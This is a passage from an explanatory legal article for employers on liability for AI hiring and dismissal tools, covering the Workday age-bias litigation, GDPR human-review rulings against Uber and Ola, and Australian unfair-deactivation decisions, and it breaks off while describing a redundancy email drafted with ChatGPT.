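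Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the November filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

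That comparison deserves some weight, since a biased feature ought to make a difference where employers use it. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere, so their experience is a poor test. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at employers that use the feature and at employers that don't. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert has not done this for age because the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages.

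The data is missing partly because of how Workday's contracts divide ownership. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. Evidence that could show whether the software is biased may exist, but Workday and some of its customers have each said the other should produce it.

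### What federal agencies do now, and the iTutorGroup settlement

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws, once backed Mobley. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency filed a brief arguing that an AI vendor could be directly liable. On April 23, 2025, after the change of administration, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

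An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. Applicants must still file a complaint with the EEOC before suing. Those with a pure disparate impact claim can now expect a letter allowing them to sue but no investigation, so they need a private lawyer. Lawyers are more likely to accept a case against a vendor with thousands of possible claimants than one against a garden center that turned away nine people. A small employer's risk from a neutral-looking tool has probably fallen for now, though a later president could reverse the order and state agencies can enforce their own laws.

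The order does not affect intentional discrimination, which was the issue in the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered the cutoff when an application with their real birth date was rejected, but the same application with a more recent birth date led to an interview. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay a total of $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, while denying wrongdoing.

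A birth-date cutoff does not require AI, although press reports often called this the first settlement over AI hiring bias. The case is almost identical to Lin's spreadsheet example. The employer chose the rule and the software applied it, so the EEOC pursued the employer, and an outside vendor would have had a good defense.

An owner could write a similar rule without noticing. If a bar owner tells an AI agent to find "a recent graduate who'll fit in with a young team", the agent may well rank applicants by graduation year. A lawyer for a rejected 52-year-old would not need statistics to argue age discrimination, because the decision record would contain the instruction in the owner's own words.

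### Does the vendor's liability let the owner off?

An owner who gets eight applications a month cannot inspect a vendor's model or test it on thousands of résumés. The vendor can do both, and can fix a fault for all its customers at once. If owners were liable for hidden defects, the vendor would have less reason to look for them. On this view, the vendor should be liable for bias in the model, rather than a small buyer who used the tool as directed.

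This is a sensible argument about who should ultimately bear the cost, but it does not describe the law. Under Lin's ruling, Workday can be sued, and so can the employers that use its software. Relying on a 1978 Supreme Court decision, she wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. Ignorance is no defense to a disparate impact claim either, because the claim does not depend on what anyone knew. In her June 2026 ruling, Lin similarly held that under California law Workday is responsible for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable.

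Shared liability also gives buyers better incentives. If buying a tool removed the employer's liability, the safest tool for an owner would be the one with the least explanation of its results, and owners would have no reason to ask vendors difficult questions. An applicant rejected by a bakery would have to sue the software company, which could not give them the job.

Workday's customers decide which features to switch on and how to configure them. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, advises employers to be able to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why. A small firm can do this with a dated page of screenshots. This record matters because Workday's main defense is that its customers made the decisions. If that defense succeeds, rejected applicants will have to seek redress from the customers.

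Reading the applications and treating the score as one opinion helps owners only if the score doesn't sway them, and experiments have found that reviewers often follow biased recommendations. In any case, Lin's theory is about whether the AI takes part in the decision, which it can do without having the last word.

The vendor's share of the liability shrinks as the tool becomes more general. A company that sells a résumé-ranking service has taken on part of the hiring, but the seller of a general-purpose chatbot probably has not, even if an owner pastes in 60 résumés and asks for the best five. No ruling in *Mobley* covers the chatbot case. The owner who built the screening process would be the obvious defendant, and perhaps the only one.

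Other applicants have brought different kinds of lawsuits over hiring software. In August 2025, Arshon Harper sued the radio company Sirius XM in Michigan, alleging that the hiring software it used had discriminated against him as a Black applicant. He did not sue the software's vendor, iCIMS. In January 2026, two job seekers sued the vendor Eightfold AI in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead of discrimination law. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and scores them for employers, and that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports. If so, the Act would give applicants the right to see the reports and correct mistakes.

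The claim against Eightfold may matter more to small employers than *Mobley* does. The credit reporting law has no minimum number of employees and does not require plaintiffs to prove a disparity. It puts duties on those who use reports as well as those who sell them. An employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting someone because of it. If courts accept that an AI score is a consumer report, a café with four staff would have to do the same.

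### Who pays in practice

A court that holds an employer liable does not automatically make the vendor share the bill. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court decided that an employer liable for sex discrimination in pay had no right under federal law to make the unions that had negotiated the wages pay part of what it owed. A court could well apply that reasoning to a software vendor, so an owner who wants the vendor to pay needs a contract that provides for it.

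The relevant contract term is an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Software vendors commonly offer one for copyright and patent claims but not for discrimination claims. Some contracts instead require the customer to indemnify the vendor for claims about how the customer used the product. Most contracts also cap what the vendor can owe, often at the fees from the previous 12 months.

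A hypothetical firm with 25 staff pays $300 a month for a screening tool. A rejected applicant sues, and the firm spends $70,000 on lawyers and $30,000 on a settlement.

| Contract and insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Owner's firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at 12 months' fees, no insurance for the claim | $3,600 | $0 | $96,400 |
| Same cap, policy with a $10,000 deductible | $0 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
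| Full indemnity for discrimination claims | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

To recover even the $3,600, the firm must show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract, which may be hard if the terms disclaim responsibility for hiring outcomes. The cap binds only the firm and the vendor, so the applicant can still sue the vendor for the full loss. A full indemnity helps only if the vendor can pay it, and a start-up with two years' funding may close before the case ends. A firm paying $300 a month has little power to negotiate, but it can compare vendors' standard terms before choosing one.

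Access to audit results is just as uneven. Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the testing in a published fact sheet did not oblige Workday to reveal the results. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing. The advice is sound for vendors, but it means that "we test for bias" on a vendor's website may refer to results that no customer will ever see.

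CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) suggests that employers negotiate for access to their own applicant and scoring data, the results of any bias tests, and the vendor's help in lawsuits. It also warns that a court or agency may infer a disparity from missing records. A small firm should at least download each applicant's score and outcome before canceling a subscription. If the vendor won't release test results, the owner can ask for selection rates by sex and age group across all its customers, which would be more informative than rates from the firm's own handful of applicants. Some state and EU laws now require certain disclosures or checks anyway.

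Insurance for this kind of claim is called employment practices liability cover. General liability policies usually exclude discrimination in hiring, and many small firms have no other policy. Insurers have also begun to exclude losses related to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These exclusions matter little for hiring claims, which general liability policies seldom cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for several kinds of business policy, that applies to losses from any actual or alleged use of AI. If similar wording appeared in an employment practices policy, the firm in the example would move from the second row of the table to the first, and its share would rise from $10,000 to $96,400.

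An owner should therefore ask the broker, in writing, whether the policy covers a claim that software unlawfully rejected a job applicant. The policy application may also include a question about whether the business uses AI in hiring. An owner who answers no because the ranking feature came bundled with the payroll program may give the insurer grounds to refuse the claim.

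## What counts as human review: the Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Derek Mobley has to prove that software put older applicants at a disadvantage. In the European Union, someone rejected or dismissed by software can also object that no human made the decision, even if it was accurate and unbiased. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to a café with four staff as well as to Uber. It is hard to say how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave one of the most detailed answers in 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

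### Decisions that need a person

A solely automated decision is one made about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A dismissal qualifies, but moving a waiter's shift from Tuesday to Wednesday normally does not. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so an agent that rejects 195 of 200 applicants without a person seeing their applications is probably making 195 such decisions.

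The law allows them when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains that an organization relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

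These exceptions are little help to a small employer who wants an agent to dismiss people. An owner who could have read the file will find it hard to argue that automation was necessary, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse when their boss asks for consent. The contract exception is more plausible for a company that receives tens of thousands of job applications.

Most owners will therefore want to keep a person in the decision, so that Article 22 does not apply. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch academic commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, the EU regulators' guidelines require that person to have more than a symbolic role and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

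### Four drivers and a risk team in Krakow

Uber sent four drivers individual messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Deactivation removes a worker's access to a platform's app, which ends the person's work there. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done, and Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes a procedure more thorough on paper than most small businesses have. Software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then examined the case. Internal protocols required them to analyze facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud, and the two had to agree.

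The District Court of Amsterdam accepted this defense in 2021. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court reasoned that the deactivations involved human intervention because two employees took the final decision. The same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case shortly before, but Uber had not responded to that claim. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court in that case ordered Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week.

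| Ruling | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, separate case | District Court | Uber must reinstate drivers it dismissed by algorithm |
| March 2021 | District Court | The four deactivations were not solely automated |
| April 4, 2023 | Court of Appeal | Three of the four were solely automated |
| October 5, 2023 | District Court | Uber owes €584,000 for not explaining the decisions |

### Why two reviewers were not enough

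The Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not shown the two employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber did not explain how they had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and based its decision on that conversation.

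The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really been involved.

The barrister Jacob Turner, who advised the drivers' side, wrote for his chambers, Fountain Court, that the court had rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". This is accurate for three of the decisions, but the result for the fourth driver shows that the defense can work. The court did not find that the reviewers in Krakow had been idle, and they may have spent an hour on each driver. But in those three cases Uber failed to show what the reviewers had contributed, even though it had protocols, logs and employees.

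An interview is imperfect evidence of a real review. A manager can hold one after making up their mind, and a careful reviewer might clear a driver using the trip data alone. The court treated the interview as evidence of human involvement but did not require one in every case. Still, an interview is hard to fake afterwards, because the worker will remember whether it took place. The worker can also supply facts that the software never had, such as a road closure that explains a long detour.

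### Rides, pay, ratings and fraud scores

Drivers also wanted to know how the companies' software treated them while they were still working. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Uber's drivers used it to ask how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set trip prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how trips were allocated. The court held that both companies had wrongly refused these requests, according to WageIndicator's summaries of the two cases.

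Metikoš explains that the court limited this right to decisions covered by Article 22, so by granting requests about matching, pricing and fraud scores, it treated these systems as making solely automated decisions with significant effects. Matching can affect a driver significantly because the system makes these decisions all day and so determines much of the driver's income, even though one lost trip costs only a few pounds. A rota agent that gives the busiest shifts to the waiters with the highest sales could have a similar effect over a few months, especially where tips make up much of their pay.

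Metikoš disagrees with the court's narrow reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person takes the final step, and the worker then has just as much reason to want an explanation. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority ordered a company to provide an explanation in such a case. Metikoš concedes that the text of the GDPR supports either reading. The Amsterdam approach rewards owners for properly reviewing a dismissal instead of rubber-stamping it, but it does so by letting them tell the employee less about the agent.

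Where the right applies, the company must disclose the factors it considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. This works for a scoring system in which someone has assigned ten points to canceled trips and five to detours. The requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because an owner can hand over the instructions and the attendance file, but nobody set a weight for lateness.

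Uber and Ola argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. Dutch law lets a company withhold information to protect the rights of others, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. The court held that refusing to explain anything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could have given a partial explanation that left out the sensitive details. A small firm that rents its agent from a vendor may have no secrets of its own, but the vendor might not give it the information its employees are entitled to.

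### The penalty and the €825 million fine

On October 5, 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had failed to give two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the explanation that the Court of Appeal had ordered. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, says that Uber had only supplied more detail about its human reviewers, whose role the higher court had already dismissed as symbolic. At €4,000 a day, the €584,000 penalty covered 146 days, and the judge refused to cap it. She thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked.

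Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in a database of platform cases, gives this penalty as its only update and lists no further appeal or settlement.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention".

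Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That number covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it probably understates how many people the case concerned. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

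The regulator's position on suspensions matters to small employers even if the fine is reduced on appeal. An owner who would never let an agent dismiss anyone might still let it take a cleaner off next week's rota while it looks into a complaint. A cleaner paid by the hour would lose a week's wages, and the regulator treated even temporary loss of income as significant.

Pay and matching are also back in court, in a collective action that a foundation has brought against Uber for drivers in seven countries. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out the foundation's claims. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour under Uber's automated system, losing €7,508 a year on average. These figures are preliminary and come from one side, and they also imply that about half the drivers did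 not earn less.

### When a score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a different problem, in which a person decides but relies heavily on an automated score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, the Dutch government wrote that Article 22 therefore applies when the outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated score, even if a person makes the final decision.

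The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA arrived at the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. Judge Lin saw a similar gap in the Workday case. An owner who interviews only applicants with a vendor's score above 80 is in much the same position as the bank. The vendor may be making an automated decision about each applicant, and interviewing those who score above 80 doesn't give the rejected applicants a human review.

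In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Sending her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A business that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This supports the Amsterdam court's refusal to let Uber and Ola withhold everything.

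A small firm can produce the same kind of explanation. If an agent rejected an applicant for a kitchen job, the owner can rerun the application with two more years' experience or a food hygiene certificate and see whether the answer changes. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the owner should repeat each version several times.

### Britain's rewrite and the EU's proposal

Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in Britain, but the law there has since changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Businesses can now make solely automated decisions for more reasons, without fitting one of the three exceptions. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such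 as health, so an agent that assesses sick notes needs more care than one that counts late arrivals.

The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the central question remains the same. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A British owner whose review was not meaningful has not necessarily broken the law, but must offer the employee a meaningful one on request. In the EU, the same owner may have had no right to let the agent decide.

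The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Its draft of Article 22 would let a business treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would remove the most obvious objection to automated hiring, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

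The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, allows a platform to use software to flag a driver, but Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human can decide to suspend or fire one. None of Article 22's exceptions applies to that rule, so even a driver's consent would not allow software to make the decision.

The directive also requires that reviewers have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A worker who loses access must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can ask for a review, and the platform must answer that request in writing within two weeks. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software merely supported, which closes much of the gap that troubled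 Metikoš.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Stawiska (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026) and Haász (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

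A directive mainly binds governments until they write it into national law, so until then a courier in Berlin generally can't sue a private platform for breaking it. Article 22 of the GDPR already protects that courier because it applies without a national law.

The directive covers businesses that organize people's work at a customer's request through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor those workers or make decisions about them. An ordinary restaurant is not such a platform, even if an AI agent runs its rota. A firm with eight cleaners could well qualify if software sends them to customers who book online, because the definition has no minimum size.

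### A dismissal approved in two minutes

The rulings and guidelines set no minimum time for a review, but they suggest which facts would persuade a court that one took place. The reviewer's authority, competence and the information they saw are factors taken directly from the EU guidelines. Time also matters, because a reviewer needs enough of it to read the file before weighing it. A record of disagreement is useful because the Court of Appeal was interested in examples and figures.

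A hypothetical restaurant in Utrecht has 12 staff and an AI agent that tracks attendance. On a busy Friday, the agent recommends dismissing a waiter who was late for nine of the last 20 shifts. The owner reads the message in the kitchen and taps "approve" two minutes later, and the agent sends the letter.

| Fact | What would help the owner in court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information seen | The shift records, earlier warnings and the waiter's explanation | A three-line summary by the agent |
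| Competence | Knowledge of the staff rules and of the agent's likely errors | The owner knew the rules but not that the agent counted agreed shift swaps as lateness |
| Time | Enough to check the main facts | Two minutes during dinner service |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse or choose a milder step | Complete |
| Record of disagreement | Earlier refusals or changes, with reasons | The owner had approved all 11 previous recommendations |

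The owner's only advantage over most corporate reviewers is greater authority, since those reviewers may have targets to meet and a boss to please. But authority the owner didn't use is poor evidence of a review. The owner did less than Uber's team claimed to have done, and nobody spoke to the waiter, so a court that followed the Amsterdam judgment would probably treat this dismissal as solely automated.

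The owner might answer that the two-minute approval came after months of working beside the waiter. If the owner had watched the waiter arrive late and talked to him about it twice, a quick approval could be the last step in a real decision. That argument is sound, but it needs evidence, such as a dated note of those talks. Andon Labs could have made a similar argument about the dismissal Luna recommended, since its staff apparently knew of warnings that were missing from the agent's files.

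The 11 approvals alone prove little, because even an owner who disagrees with one recommendation in ten would approve 11 in a row about 31% of the time (0.9^11). A restaurant will never have the thousands of cases from which Uber could have produced figures, so its owner needs to record a sentence or two of reasons for each decision. "Checked the rota, two of the nine were agreed swaps, still seven" is much better evidence than a log entry of "approved".

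An owner can also give the agent a smaller role. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advising the Dutch government on how public bodies select cases for inspection, accepted automated selection if a person then carries out a meaningful review. The restaurant's agent could likewise report that the waiter had been late nine times without recommending an outcome, so that the owner has to find out why and decide what to do.

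### Whether a small firm can afford it

Small firms can reasonably object to the cost of human review. Uber can pay for a risk team, but the restaurant's owner bought the agent because they had no time for paperwork. The rule also seems uneven, because an owner who sacks a waiter after two minutes' thought about an agent's recommendation may have broken Article 22, even though the same decision made just as quickly without software would be allowed under it.

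The unevenness is smaller than it looks, because an owner who acts without an agent has to notice the lateness, remember the warnings and decide that dismissal is the right response before the two minutes begin. With an agent, possibly no person has done any of this. Employment law in many countries also penalizes hasty dismissals by humans, and Australia's rules on unfair deactivation extend similar protection to platform workers.

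The time spent on review depends on how many significant decisions a firm makes. A review takes an hour if the owner spends 20 minutes on the records, 30 minutes with the waiter and 10 minutes writing down the reasons. A restaurant with 12 staff might dismiss two people a year, so reviewing dismissals would take about two hours. The hundreds of routine decisions about napkins and table bookings don't need this kind of review, and a decent employer would meet the waiter anyway.

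The objection is strongest in hiring. If 200 people apply for a job, reading each application for three minutes takes ten hours. An owner could let the agent reject most of them and offer every rejected applicant a human review. If one in 20 asked and each review took ten minutes, the owner would spend 90 to 100 minutes. British law now allows this approach in most cases. In the EU, its legality depends on whether 200 applications are enough to make automation necessary, which is doubtful. The EU AI Act also adds separate duties for software that screens applicants.

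Reviewing rejections only when applicants ask also relies on them to spot the agent's mistakes. Someone who gets a two-line rejection can't easily tell whether the agent misread a date or found better candidates, so many people with good grounds for a review won't ask for one. An owner who reviews only on request should at least read 20 of the rejected applications at random, which takes an hour. If two or three of those applicants deserved an interview, the agent has probably turned away many more, and the owner should read the rest.

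## Fair dismissal in Australia: an Uber Eats rider and a redundancy letter written with ChatGPT

Article 22 of the GDPR helps a dismissed worker only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Dismissal law in many countries applies whether a manager, a program or both made the decision. The employer must have a fair reason and, however good that reason is, must also follow a fair process. Lawyers call this procedural fairness, and it mostly means telling the worker what the problem is and considering the reply before deciding.

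Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, applies these rules to employees and, since 2025, to many platform workers. It has ruled on Uber Eats' automated removal of a rider and on two small employers that dismissed staff with messages written by ChatGPT.

### Who the Deactivation Code protects

Australia's unfair dismissal law covers employees, so a courier working as a contractor generally had no claim under it after losing access to an app. In 2024, Parliament created a separate claim for unfair deactivation. The Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) sets out who can use it. The worker must be "employee-like", meaning a contractor who does most of the work personally and has, for example, little bargaining power and little authority over the work. The worker must also have used the platform regularly for at least six months.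 An average of 60 hours a month or three days a week is regular enough, according to *Uber loses battle over driver's nine-week overseas break*, a report in the personnel trade magazine HRD.

Australia's definition of a platform has no minimum size, like the one in the EU's Platform Work Directive. The Australian definition covers an app, website or system that allocates work to contractors if the operator also handles their pay.

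The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code requires a platform to send a worker a preliminary notice before removing them, with enough information for the worker to answer it, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre explains. The worker can reply and get help from a union. The platform must then consider the reply and announce its decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A deactivation that complies with the Code is not unfair. Otherwise, the Commission considers whether there was a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, which of the Code's steps the platform followed, and anything else it finds relevant.

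### An 85% target that required nine out of ten

Umair Ayyub had worked through Uber since 2018. He drove passengers on more than 18,000 trips and then made 5,856 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra, with no recorded complaint about a defective order. In late 2024 Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85%, but did not tell him until February 21, 2025. He then received automated warnings, and Uber Eats removed him on July 8, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

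Customers and merchants could rate a delivery thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating. Ayyub had 20 thumbs-down in his last 100 rated trips before the preliminary notice. If the 7.2% rate applied to him, those 100 ratings came from about 1,390 deliveries, so roughly one delivery in 70 drew a thumbs-down. Some customers who left no rating may have been dissatisfied, but the score did not capture their views. Nine of the 20 thumbs-down had no explanation. A merchant gave "no delivery bag" as the reason for another, although Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

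Uber Eats never told drivers how it measured the rating. It kept a running score from the date it first notified the driver, and separately required 85% over the last ten rated trips, which meant at least nine approvals. A driver whose customers approve 90% of the time, which is above the target, would still fail the ten-trip test about 26% of the time.

After his final warning, Ayyub's rating rose to 85.7%, but his earlier ratings kept the running score below 85%. The 85.7% may come from very few ratings, since six thumbs-up out of seven gives that figure. Still, Uber Eats was treating equally small samples as grounds for removal.

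The software sent the preliminary notice before any person took part in the process. A review team in the Philippines or India then assessed Ayyub's reply, but its members could consider only five prescribed matters. He had written about Canberra's parking, its traffic and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. None of these was on the list, so even a reviewer who believed him could not have acted on his explanation. Uber's own rules restricted the reviewers here, which is a different problem from the one in Amsterdam, where Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

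On April 10, 2026, three members of the Commission, hearing an appeal as a Full Bench, ruled that the removal was unfair. They read the Code as requiring "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". They also found that Uber Eats had applied the target unreasonably, because it judged Ayyub partly on ratings he received before he knew about the target. The bench called the approach "illogical and arbitrary", according to Ittimani (2026) in *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*.

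Uber Eats also breached the Code in two other ways. It made its decision on June 3 but took five weeks to tell Ayyub. Its warnings also advised him that he could get help from "a person" without mentioning that this could be a union delegate. When warnings come from an automated template, even a small omission like this affects every worker who receives one.

The bench ordered Uber Eats to restore Ayyub's access, found that he should receive lost pay, and told the two sides to work out the amount. The Commission can't order compensation beyond lost pay in a deactivation case. The Fair Work Commission's *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) explains the usual calculation, which starts from average weekly earnings and deducts any replacement income and the expenses the worker avoided. Rehman had averaged $504.87 a week (sums in these cases are in Australian dollars) and was off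 the platform for 67 days, so his claim would start at about $4,830, before deductions for fuel and other savings.

Before Ayyub's appeal, two Commission decisions had accepted the 85% target, and Deputy President Dean had ruled against Ayyub in January. The drivers in the two earlier cases had no lawyers, but Ayyub had a union and a barrister, who raised issues nobody had argued before. An employer therefore shouldn't assume its process is lawful just because it has survived a few challenges from unrepresented workers.

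### A removal that Uber defended successfully

In February 2026 Dean rejected a claim from a driver named Anwar, and this time the result stood. Four riders had accused Anwar of rude and aggressive behavior, including suggestive remarks to two young women. Dean found that Uber had issued warnings and notices and considered Anwar's responses before making a final decision, according to FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). A Full Bench refused permission to appeal in May. In November, Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported that the court had found that his further challenge had no reasonable prospect of success. Neither body reheard the whole case, so the outcome depends mainly on Dean's findings.

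The seriousness of the complaints does not explain why Uber won. HR Leader describes a driver who kept working despite more than 15 complaints because Uber had not followed the Code. The Fair Work Commission's decision in *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) shows in detail how a platform can lose such a case.

A customer told Uber Eats that Khan had asked her, at 1 a.m. on a dark road, whether she was alone. When a member of Uber's safety team phoned him, Khan asked which delivery the complaint was about. The caller gave him only the date and would not confirm whether the customer was a woman. Khan then described an angry, apparently drunk customer and called that person "he". The commissioner noted that the complainant was a woman, so Khan was probably describing a different delivery.

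Just after midnight on July 20, 2025, Uber Eats restored Khan's access, warned him and invited a reply. At 1:24 that afternoon it suspended him again and sent a preliminary deactivation notice. The commissioner found that the company had not complied with the Code and ordered it to reactivate his account and restore his lost pay.

| | Ayyub (Uber Eats lost) | Khan (Uber Eats lost) | Anwar (Uber won) |
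|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason for removal** | Rating below 85% | Two complaints of sexual misconduct | Four complaints of rude and aggressive behavior |
| **Information given** | The target, but not the method of measuring it | The date of the latest complaint, but not the delivery | Warnings and notices that satisfied the Commission |
| **Worker's reply** | Reviewers could not consider his main explanations | He probably described the wrong customer | Uber considered it before deciding |

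Uber argues that the Commission's approach puts passengers at risk. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports on a driver whom three passengers accused of speeding, partly while he was using social media. Uber's records put him at 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone and 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone. Commissioner Stephen Crawford reinstated him because Uber had supplied too little raw driving data to support its speed figures, the passengers gave no evidence, and Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints. Uber has appealed, saying that Crawford disregarded the security risks of identifying complainants, and wants the law changed.

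Uber's concern for complainants is reasonable, especially in food delivery, where the courier knows the customer's address. But giving the Commission the raw speed data would not have endangered anyone. If an owner's AI agent reports that a van driver is speeding or a cashier's till is short, the owner should keep the original data as well as the agent's summary, because the summary alone may not be enough if it is challenged.

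### A redundancy email from Geelong

Millet Hospitality ran a serviced apartment complex in Geelong, near Melbourne. New hotels had taken some of its business, its property manager had left, and the owner was trying to run the complex himself. On the evening of May 26, 2025, he emailed Hayley Lord, the housekeeping supervisor since 2020, to say her job would end in a month. He had used ChatGPT to help write the email.

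McCullough Robertson's *AI & ERS* (2025) quotes the email's central sentence: "we have made the difficult decision to remove the Housekeeping Supervisor position". The email offered to discuss part-time or casual work, but the owner would go ahead as planned if Lord did not respond by June 3.

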